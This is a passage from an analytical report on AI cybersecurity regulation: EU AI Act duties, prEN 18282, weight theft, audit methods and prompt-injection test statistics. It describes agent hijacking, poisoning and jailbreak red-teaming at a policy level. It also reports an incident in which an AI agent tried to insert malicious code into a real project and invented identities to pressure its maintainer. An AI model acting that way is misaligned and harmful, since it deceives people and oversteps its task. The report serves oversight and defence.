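For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures against confidentiality attacks, which Nolte and colleagues take to include the theft of model weights. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable general models, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

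The article does not define "adequate". Recital 115 lists risks that providers should consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised access and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains the details. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and the AI Office, which enforces the duty, can assess them against it.

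Under the code, a provider first states which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include outside attackers other than states, insiders and any others the provider has reason to expect. That is roughly RAND's level 3, with more for a model that states are likely to want. For weights it has not released, the provider should then take measures such as these, or others that achieve the same aims:

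- keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights
- encrypt them in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- raise an alert if someone copies them to a device outside the provider's control
- restrict which people and programs can reach them, and review that access regularly
- harden the software that reads them, for example by limiting how fast it can send data out
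- check the background of staff who have access, and have outsiders test the defences

A supervisor can check most of these from documents and logs without holding the weights, which avoids creating another copy that could be stolen.

The measures address theft of model weights much better than distillation, in which a customer copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. A provider could keep perfect records of its weights while a competitor collected 151 million answers through its ordinary service. Accounts opened with stolen cards are arguably a form of unauthorised access, which the recital mentions, so the AI Office could ask what a provider does about them. However, a distiller never takes the model itself, which is what Article 55 requires the provider to protect. The argument for including distillation is mostly about safety. Anthropic reports from its own research that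 a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied answers barely cover those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

### Why a recall cannot undo a theft

Recalling a stolen model does not take the thief's copy out of use, whereas recalling a dangerous toaster removes it from someone's kitchen. The recall order binds the provider, who still has the original, but has no effect on the thief. It may make things worse, because honest customers lose the service while the thief's copy keeps running. The provider cannot update, monitor or switch off that copy, and cannot invalidate stolen weights as it could a stolen password.

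RAND counts one clear case and one debatable case of a leading model leaking permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Once people have posted a model file on enough sites, removing it from one achieves little.

An authority can still give useful orders after a theft. It can require the provider to close the route the thief used and to warn deployers, since the thief can now test attacks on an exact copy of the model their systems depend on. The provider can also move its customers to a new model, which weakens attacks designed for the old one but may not stop them. If a model leaks training data, a provider that hosts it can replace it with a version trained without that data, but anything already extracted remains exposed. Most of the value of Article 55 therefore lies in what providers do before a theft, which is also the best time for supervisors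 to act.

Some providers publish their weights. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can download, and the code's security measures apply only until the provider releases the weights or securely deletes them. The AI Act exempts many open models from some of its documentation duties but does not exempt those with systemic risk from Article 55. Securing the weights before release lets the provider finish its safety tests and still decide not to publish. After release, the security duty still makes sense for unreleased versions on the provider's servers and for the official download, which an attacker might replace with a poisoned copy.

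The code also excuses a provider from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. A release by one company can therefore lower the security expected of another. Kimi K3 was called the largest open-weights model when it came out in July 2026, and a European provider with a weaker model could cite it to justify dropping the measures. The scope of the exemption depends on what "less capable" means, since a model that is worse overall may still be better at finding software flaws. A model fine-tuned on private data may also have memorised some of it, which would make the weights worth stealing however poorly the model performs.

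## What the law requires and whether AI needs separate security duties

Article 15(5) of the AI Act is the main legal duty to protect high-risk AI systems against poisoning, hostile inputs and theft. Two of its three sentences depend on the word "appropriate". The draft standard prEN 18282 turns the paragraph's requirements into steps a provider can follow. Authorities disagree about whether AI needs its own security duties. In the United States, a leading bank regulator has told its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

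### The wording of Article 15(5)

The law firm activeMind.legal reproduces the full text of the article. Its first sentence requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance". The article does not define resilience. In ordinary security usage, a resilient system keeps working acceptably under attack and recovers afterwards, which is a lower standard than being impossible to deceive.

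A thief who copies a model's weights does not alter any of those three things, so the duty to guard against theft comes from the third sentence, which lists confidentiality attacks. Whether the list also suits hijacked AI agents is disputed.

The second sentence requires security solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which determines how strong the protection must be. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees "some element of proportionality" in this requirement. Suppose a bank retrains its credit-scoring model once a year on its own repayment records, while an online lender retrains its model weekly. Both systems are high-risk, but the lender needs stronger protection against poisoning and model extraction because anyone can send it thousands of applications.

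How much a provider spends on security also depends on whose risks it counts. Suppose an attacker poisons the bank's training data so that the model rejects 200 good applicants from one town. If the bank would have earned €300 on each loan, it loses €60,000, while 200 people may lose the chance to buy a home. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank that counted only its own loss would spend too little on protection. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard could encourage this mistake because it copies the Act's definition of "risk" but defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption, with a note about harm "to an organization".

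The third sentence covers AI-specific vulnerabilities and requires measures against them "where appropriate". These words determine whether a provider needs a particular measure at all. A provider that trains its model from scratch uses no pre-trained components, for example, so it has little reason to guard against tampering with them. However, a measure is not inappropriate just because it is difficult, and a supervisor can reasonably ask a provider to justify each measure it leaves out.

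Article 15 sets no pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate. Article 15(2), as it appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity.

The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The bank could apply the five verbs to the poisoning of its credit-scoring model as follows:

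- **Prevent:** Only a few employees can add records to the training data.
- **Detect:** Software compares each new batch of records with earlier ones and flags unusual groups of loans.
- **Respond:** When it flags a suspicious group, the bank stops automatic decisions and loan officers take over.
- **Resolve:** The bank removes the false records and either restores an earlier model or trains a new one.
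- **Control:** The model can never approve a loan above €10,000 by itself, so poisoning that the bank misses does less damage.

The draft standard uses "control" to mean a measure that limits or contains the consequences of attacks over time, which is narrower than the usual meaning among security specialists. The narrower meaning is useful because it stops providers from relying on prevention alone. Filters and special training do not reliably stop prompt injection, so providers also need a way to limit the damage when an attack gets through.

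Article 15(5) refers only to "technical solutions", whereas the draft also covers organisational ones. This matters for data poisoning by insiders, which a firm may prevent better by having two employees approve each change to the data than by buying more software.

### How the draft standard turns the duty into steps

The main clauses of prEN 18282 follow an order that a provider could use as a work plan:

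1. Describe the system's purpose and operating conditions, and the assets that need protection.
2. Identify its AI-specific vulnerabilities.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Determine which risks are relevant and which the provider will accept.
5. Select and implement measures.
6. Verify and test them.
7. Document all of this, and tell deployers what they need to know in the instructions for use.

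For the credit-scoring model, the bank might list its repayment records as an asset. It might then notice that outside loan brokers supply some of the records, that the model is trained on them unchecked, and that a dishonest broker could profit by making risky clients look safe. The bank would estimate the likelihood and harm of such fraud before choosing measures. This order helps a supervisor because it links each measure to a reason. If the bank has bought an expensive filter but cannot name the threat it addresses, the supervisor can spot the problem without testing the system.

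The step on selecting measures is the most detailed. For each of the five kinds of attack or flaw in Article 15(5), it has separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Threats to generative models have a single heading without these subdivisions, which takes up less than two pages of the draft, compared with about 11 for the rest. Providers of systems built on language models may find less guidance than providers of image classifiers, although a short text can still contain good requirements.

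The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider could follow every step and still have an outdated server that an attacker could break into. The organisational controls in one of the draft's annexes, which include good software engineering practice, are only recommendations. The Act itself is broader. Under a recital published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also consider, "as appropriate", the underlying computers and networks.

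The standard is meant for high-risk systems, but providers can also apply it to others, such as the bank's refund agent.

### Why the remaining risk matters for enforcement

The introduction to prEN 18282 includes the principle that "It is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks". The standard aims for an appropriate level of resilience and does not guarantee protection against every attack. This is realistic because nobody knows how to prove that a large model has no backdoor or will never follow a hostile instruction.

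A successful attack does not by itself prove that the provider broke the law, because the supervisor would have to show that the provider's measures were not appropriate. A defence that stops 99% of 1,000 attempts a month still lets about ten through. The useful evidence is what the provider knew, which measures were available at the time, and what happened in the successful attacks. A bank that had foreseen the attack and capped the loss at €50 would have a much stronger case than one that had never considered it.

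The security duty concerns what a provider did about a vulnerability, so a provider cannot excuse a breach by showing that every model is vulnerable. The absence of attacks does not prove compliance either, because a system with no protection may not have been attacked yet.

The principle could still weaken enforcement. Another principle in the draft lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique is not "reasonably attainable", provided that it justifies them in its technical documentation. The provider writes that justification itself, and an authority with few AI specialists may struggle to challenge a well-written one. The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution is adequate, and enforcement will depend heavily on how specific those criteria are. If they only require a provider to have considered a risk, supervisors will end up checking the documentation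 rather than whether the measures work.

Article 82 of the AI Act lets an authority demand corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If somebody discovers an attack that no reasonable provider could have foreseen, the authority can order the provider to limit the damage without finding the provider at fault.

### Presumption of conformity

A provider does not have to follow a standard, but doing so brings a legal advantage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once a harmonised standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed under the Act to meet the requirements the standard covers. The bank would otherwise have to show that its own measures were appropriate. If it followed the standard, an authority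 that disagreed would have to explain why the standard was not enough or why the bank had not followed it.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. prEN 18282 excludes conventional cybersecurity, so following it would not create a presumption that the bank's servers and passwords are secure.

No provider can rely on prEN 18282 yet. National standards bodies began reviewing the draft on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a European Parliament briefing of 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had been published by then. The others, including the one on cybersecurity, were still in development. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and CEN-CENELEC missed both deadlines.

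To save time, CEN-CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure, described in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the national bodies approve a draft at the review stage, CEN-CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave their comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 goes through this procedure, an error that reviewers found in the summer of 2026 could remain in the first published version, and providers who followed the standard could still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

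### Self-assessment

Providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including credit-scoring systems, assess their own compliance. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system checks it against the requirements, completes the technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system conforms. No outsider has to examine the system before the bank starts using it. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but a supervisor may be the first independent body to examine the bank's defences, perhaps after an attack.

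Some product laws let manufacturers avoid assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation, if they follow harmonised standards. For products that contain high-risk AI, Article 43 of the AI Act, as amended by the 2026 regulation, allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without a cybersecurity standard, a manufacturer could therefore need a notified body even if all the other standards were ready.

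A self-assessing provider also needs information from its suppliers. The amended Article 25 requires suppliers of models, tools and components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help they will give the provider. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The 2026 regulation makes a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. With this change, a bank that builds a credit-scoring system on another company's model could insist on learning the model's known weaknesses before signing the declaration.

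### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its main duties are to design products securely and to manage vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. The Act will apply in full by the end of 2027.

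Some products are subject to both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under a new paragraph in Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 regulation repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

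Under a recital in the EUR-Lex text of the 2026 regulation, the system counts as compliant only "in so far as" the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the requirements of Article 15. A manufacturer therefore cannot ignore poisoned training data just because it encrypts its data, issues regular updates and closes every known software flaw. A supervisor should check whether the declaration mentions poisoning, hostile inputs and theft of the model. If it covers only passwords and updates, the manufacturer has not shown that it meets the AI-specific part of the duty.

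The link is of little use to a bank that builds a scoring system only for itself, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products on the market. It is more relevant to a software company that sells such a system to 50 banks.

### The new dates and the systems they leave out

The 2026 regulation delayed Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, 16 months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. Someone who wanted stricter security could agree that Brussels has only gained time, but object instead to the period before Article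 15 applies.

The gap will last longer for some systems. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 15 may never apply to it. For products, the exemption depends on the date of the first unit, so a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an old model under the same exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

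This exemption may discourage security improvements. Suppose the bank considers rebuilding its old system so that a misled model can do less harm. If the rebuild counts as a significant change in design, the whole system becomes subject to the Act, with all its compliance costs. The bank might instead add another filter and leave the design as it is. The regulation does not specify whether routine retraining on new data counts as a significant change, although retraining can introduce poisoned records just as a redesign can. Supervisors could reduce the problem by explaining early which security improvements a provider can make without losing the exemption.

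### What the AI Office can do now

The AI Office has had two sets of enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, one of which concerns general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, the Commission's action plan lists powers to request information, access the model for evaluations, and issue orders to reduce risks. If these fail, the Office can impose fines, restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

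The other set concerns AI systems that only the Office supervises. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on a model from another company in the same group, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The regulation leaves national authorities to supervise some systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the financial sector.

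For the systems it supervises, the Office can order corrections and impose fines. It can also:

- inspect companies remotely or at their premises, and copy their records
- order a company to keep any data and documents it needs for an investigation
- appoint independent experts and auditors to help
- accept a company's promise to fix a problem and make the promise legally binding
- recover the full cost of its work in cases of non-compliance

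The order to keep data is especially useful after an attack, because conversation logs and old versions of a model may be the only evidence of how the attacker got in. A company that routinely deletes them after 30 days could destroy that evidence unintentionally. A binding promise from the company can be quicker than a full decision, and the Office can reopen the case if the company breaks it.

The Office already has powers over AI systems, but the duties it will enforce with them do not yet apply. If a developer's own high-risk assistant is easy to hijack, the Office cannot punish a breach of Article 15 before December 2027. It can already enforce Article 55, on the security of the most capable models. For now, the AI Act therefore protects the weights of a large model more than the customers of systems built on it.

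### The argument for separate duties

The argument that AI needs security duties of its own has four premises:

1. Trained models have weaknesses that ordinary software does not have.
2. Ordinary security work does not find or remove most of these weaknesses.
3. General security laws do not make firms deal with them.
4. Firms will not do enough about them voluntarily.

If all four are true, the law should name these weaknesses and require firms to address them. A recital in the 2026 regulation supports this view. It describes vulnerability to attack as one of the "specific risks inherent to AI systems" and adds that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it.

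There is good evidence that trained models have weaknesses that programs following written rules do not. For example, a few hundred poisoned training documents can give a language model a hidden behaviour.

Ordinary security measures only partly protect AI systems. A virus scanner does not detect hostile instructions in the text of an email, and no patch reliably removes a backdoor from a model. But ordinary measures such as refund caps and access limits are often the best way to limit the damage, and they work even when nobody understands why the model went wrong.

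Whether general laws are enough depends on how supervisors interpret them. The Commission's action plan lists several that already apply alongside the AI Act, including the Cyber Resilience Act and, for the financial sector, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The plan describes the framework as robust to new threats if authorities implement it effectively. A bank's general duty to manage technology risks can easily cover prompt injection, but it does not explicitly require anyone to look for it. A bank could hire conventional security testers, receive a clean report and honestly believe that its AI agent was safe.

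The evidence is weakest on what firms would do voluntarily. Bunq had its assistant tested although it had no AI-specific duty to do so. Article 15(5) does not yet apply to anyone, so nobody can compare firms that are subject to it with firms that are not. Incentives provide better support for this premise. A bank that loses its own money to fraudsters has a strong reason to act, but the bank loses little if an attack mainly harms applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

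The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose failures hurt people outside the firm, and for weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. It is weaker for separate rules on access, approvals and spending limits, because a firm needs those controls whether or not it uses AI.

### The OCC's alternative

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading for most readers because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The OCC uses the term for all the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, including chatbots that explain overdraft fees, as well as for their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It cites an executive order for the change.

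The framework tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category". Banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a bank is willing to take) for AI. The OCC reasons that AI introduces or changes risks in categories that banks already manage. For example, the refund agent creates an operational risk if it pays a fraudster and a compliance risk if it misleads customers about their rights. Departments with experience and budgets already manage both. With a separate AI category, two departments could each assume that the other was in charge.

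The framework is guidance for examiners and creates no new duties for banks. Its 16 components include cybersecurity, operational resilience and testing, and it describes the considerations in them as illustrative. The main principle is that a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. An examiner who finds weak security can therefore require a change only under the bank's existing duties.

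Under the EU Act, the bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk and its refund agent is not. The OCC's approach could rank the agent as the riskier of the two. Its framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, while separate guidance on model risk covers other models. The framework bases risk on the possible consequences, how much the AI can do by itself and how closely people oversee it. In one of its examples, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This way of assessing risk matches attackers' interests better than the EU's categories do.

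### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The UK takes a position between the two. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The government argued that AI differs enough from other software to need its own code, citing data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples. ETSI, a European standards organisation, later based a technical specification and then the European standard EN 304 223 on the code.

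The code and the standard have 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. Some are specific to AI, such as documenting data, models and prompts, while others apply to any software, such as securing infrastructure and installing updates. The main difference in content from prEN 18282 is that prEN 18282 leaves out ordinary security. A small company may find one combined list easier to use. Combining them also makes sense because attackers often exploit a learned weakness and an ordinary one together, as in the attack on Cline.

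EN 304 223 is a European standard, but following it does not give a provider the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the Act's standards on high-risk systems, and the only harmonised one published by October 2026 concerns quality management. A provider that follows EN 304 223 may still have good security, and can use that as evidence of conformity.

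| | Article 15(5) and prEN 18282 | UK code and EN 304 223 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The article binds providers from December 2027 or August 2028; the standard is optional | Voluntary | Guidance for examiners |
| Main coverage | High-risk systems | AI systems generally | Banks' generative AI and agents |
| Ordinary security | Part of the legal duty, but outside the draft standard | In the same list as AI-specific security | Part of existing bank supervision |

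### The best replies on each side

The best argument for the OCC's approach over the EU's is that a list of attacks goes out of date, as Article 15(5) shows by omitting prompt injection. An examiner who starts with what an agent can do, and what would happen if somebody misused it, doesn't need a list that must be amended when a new attack appears. Examiners can also use the OCC's framework now, whereas the EU's duty doesn't take effect for another year.

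A defender of the EU's approach could argue that the OCC can do without separate duties only because it supervises banks, which already have risk departments, auditors and regular visits from examiners. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may have none of these, and no supervisor with a general power over its security. If the law does not require such a company to consider poisoned data, it's possible that nobody will consider it. Binding duties also give applicants and customers some protection when the provider would rather not spend money on security.

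Supporters of the UK's approach can point out that its code was available almost two years before the forecast publication date of prEN 18282, and that it covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. One objection is that a voluntary code mostly influences firms that already care about security. Large customers can partly overcome this by making the code a contract requirement, as a hospital could when it buys a triage system.

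The disagreement is smaller than it looks because "separate" can mean different things. The OCC objects to a separate risk category, but its framework still directs examiners to AI-specific risks. The draft European standard names AI-specific attacks, but it "does not establish a separate risk management system", and its results go into the provider's existing one. Under both approaches, the bank's ordinary risk department would consider poisoning and prompt injection. They differ on whether a firm that fails to do this should be open to legal penalties.

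On that question, the EU has the better case for firms without a strong sector supervisor, and the OCC has a reasonable case for banks. The 2026 regulation moves the EU a little towards the OCC's view. It removes machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit AI Act duties such as those in Article 15. For a medical device, the Commission should consider whether existing rules would make a manufacturer look for poisoned training data as well as stolen passwords.

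## Auditing and testing AI systems against attack

A supervisor can check a firm's security measures by reading documents, testing individual safeguards, attacking a copy of the system, or attacking the system that customers use. These methods differ a good deal in what they can prove.

### Four ways to examine a system

In a document review, the supervisor reads the firm's description of the system, its list of threats and its test reports. A review of the bank's refund agent might reveal that nobody had considered hostile text in payment descriptions. The documents show what the bank knew and decided, but not whether its measures work.

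Control testing checks whether a particular safeguard works as the firm claims. If a bank's payment software should reject refunds above €50, an inspector can submit one for €51. The result is close to conclusive, because ordinary software applies the same rule every time. However, it doesn't show that the bank chose the right safeguard, since a fraudster could still request €50 a hundred times.

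In adversarial testing, testers attack the AI system, usually a copy of it, and count how often they succeed. A single successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but testing cannot prove that it has none, even if every attack fails.

In live red-teaming, a team pursues an attacker's goal, such as getting money out of a bank, by attacking a system in real use, often without warning the staff. This can show whether several small weaknesses combine into a serious one, and whether anyone notices the attack. But a team that follows three routes in a month learns little about other routes, and its results do not give a meaningful success rate.

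Tests with automated attackers can also harm outsiders. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and, without being told to deceive anyone, invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A supervisor who allows an automated attacker near a live banking system should therefore restrict what it can reach and have a person ready to stop it.

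*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides checks into controls, which examine a firm's processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls. Five of its seven checks on robustness are tests, but only one of those, red teaming, concerns attackers. The instruction for that test is to "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted". An inspector who took this literally could mark the check as passed even if every attack had succeeded, so a supervisor should always ask for the results too.

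### What an authority can demand under Article 74

Article 74 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives market surveillance authorities access to high-risk systems in two stages. In the first, the provider must give "full access" to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them for its work. Where appropriate, the authority can view the data remotely.

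An authority with access to the data behind a credit-scoring model could check whether the loans from one broker look suspiciously safe. It could also compare the test data with the training data. Suppose a provider reports that its model resisted 300 attacks, but the texts used in 240 of them were also in the training data. The model may have learned to recognise those texts, so only the other 60 attacks are good evidence of how it would handle a new one.

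In the second stage, the authority gets the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. In practice, the authority has to test first and record what the tests could not settle. The requirements for uses such as credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, so before then an authority would struggle to show that it needs the code.

Article 74 also lets authorities use some of their inspection and sampling powers remotely. This suits hosted models, because an inspector can test a chatbot from the office under a cover identity.

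The bank's refund agent is not a high-risk system, so neither stage of access applies to it. The financial supervisor would have to use its ordinary banking powers to get the same documents.

### What access to the model's internals adds

Article 74 does not mention weights, but access to them can greatly help an audit of a simple model. Suppose a credit-scoring model requires 60 points for approval and adds half a point for every month that applicants say they have spent in their current job. An auditor who has the weights can see that an applicant with 58 points could gain approval by inventing four months, and can then check which of the other figures are easiest to fake. An auditor who sees only "approved" or "refused" would need many trial applications to discover this and might miss it.

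For a system built on a large language model, it helps to distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Attack the system as an outsider would | Why an attack failed, and whether the agent did something that its answer left out |
| Also the standing instructions, settings and logs | See every tool request, and switch off safeguards one at a time | How the system would react to inputs that nobody tried |
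| Also the weights | Calculate hostile inputs, and scan for some kinds of backdoor | Whether a well-hidden backdoor remains |

The second level is often the most useful. If 299 of 300 attacks on the refund agent fail, an outsider would conclude that the model is robust. An auditor who can switch off the filter in front of the model might find that the model obeys all 300 attacks, so the bank's protection depends almost entirely on that filter.

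The technology news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Someone who saw only the second figure could not tell how much of the resistance came from the model and how much from the safeguards.

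Testers without internal access imitate an outside attacker, while those with full access are closer to an insider or a thief who has copied the weights. Attackers can do better once they know how a defence works, as Nasr and colleagues found with one of the 12 defences they tested. A test report should therefore state what the testers knew, because a low attack success rate is much weaker evidence of security if they had to guess which tools the agent had.

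### The testing clause of prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 devotes one clause, about three pages long, to verification and testing. After a heading for general requirements, its published contents list these topics:

- life cycle triggers, which are presumably the events that call for a test
- types of cybersecurity testing
- poisoning resistance testing
- adversarial testing, with separate headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows
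- confidentiality testing
- model or algorithm exploitation testing
- composite and red-team testing
- acceptance criteria

The headings largely match the attacks in Article 15(5). Prompt injection has no heading of its own, but a provider could test for it under adversarial testing or red-teaming. The heading on composite testing is welcome because attackers often combine weaknesses, as they could in the Cline case.

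Enforcement will depend most on the acceptance criteria, since the Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks. A criterion such as "no attack succeeded" would reward providers for testing less. If each attack on a system has a 1% chance of success, a provider has a 90% chance of seeing no attack succeed in 10 attempts, but a 5% chance in 300. Any useful criterion therefore needs to set a minimum number of attempts.

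### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers attack the refund agent 300 times and every attack fails. Let p be the chance that any one attack succeeds. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all n of them fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the testers look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

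(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

When no attack succeeds, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So an agent can withstand 300 attacks in a row and still be one that a patient fraudster would probably defeat. To show with 95% confidence that somebody who tries 100 times has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the bank would need about 5,800 independent attacks that all fail. That is possible with automated testing but far too many to write by hand, which is another reason to limit the damage from a successful attack as well as the number of successes.

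The attempts also have to be different enough to count as independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. The same applies to failed attacks. If the bank's 300 attempts consist of 10 attacks sent 30 times each, and each attack gets the same result every time, the bank has run only 10 independent tests, and the upper limit is about 26% instead of 1%.

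The calculation also ignores that an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to work. If the chance of success rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 5% on the hundredth, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests, using jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks. A bank that only replays a list of known attacks may therefore get a clean result and still be easy to attack.

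Testers often use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and its errors can distort the measured success rate. If the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly labels 1% of failed attacks as successes, 10,000 attempts will produce about 10 real successes and 100 false ones. For an agent, the log of tool requests is usually better evidence, because it shows whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as making a payment.

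### The agent-hijacking tests of January 2025

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests covered agent hijacking, the institute's term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The model tested, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, but the method is still instructive.

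The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The agent received an ordinary task, came across hostile text while doing it, and counted as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed these on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

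The model was the same in both measurements. An auditor who stopped at the 11% result would have measured only its resistance to old attacks, which is where it had improved since the previous version. Testing on held-out tasks is also important, because an attack might work only on the examples used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking simulations, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular bank.

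The testers also compared five goals that an attacker might have. The average success rate was 57%, but the goals varied widely in difficulty and harm. One was to send a harmless email, and another was to send the attacker the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. If attacks on the refund agent make it add a silly greeting 40% of the time and leak another customer's balance 1% of the time, the average is about 20%, which is far from either rate. A supervisor should ask for a separate figure for each goal.

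The testers repeated each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost 100%, so some attacks must have succeeded easily while others consistently failed.

More recent figures show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes measurements that Anthropic published in July 2026. The last column below shows what the formula for independent attempts predicts from the first attempt alone.

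| Model and source | First attempt | After repeated attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, without extra safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier on Security) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
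| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form a ranking. They show that nobody can reliably calculate the success rate after many attempts from the rate for one, so a supervisor should ask for both measurements. Even when the measured rates are lower than predicted, some scenarios can still be highly vulnerable. Suppose one scenario in ten is open to attack, and each attempt there works 47% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is only 4.7%, but an attacker who finds a vulnerable scenario will succeed about half the time on the first try.

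### A competition with 272,000 attacks

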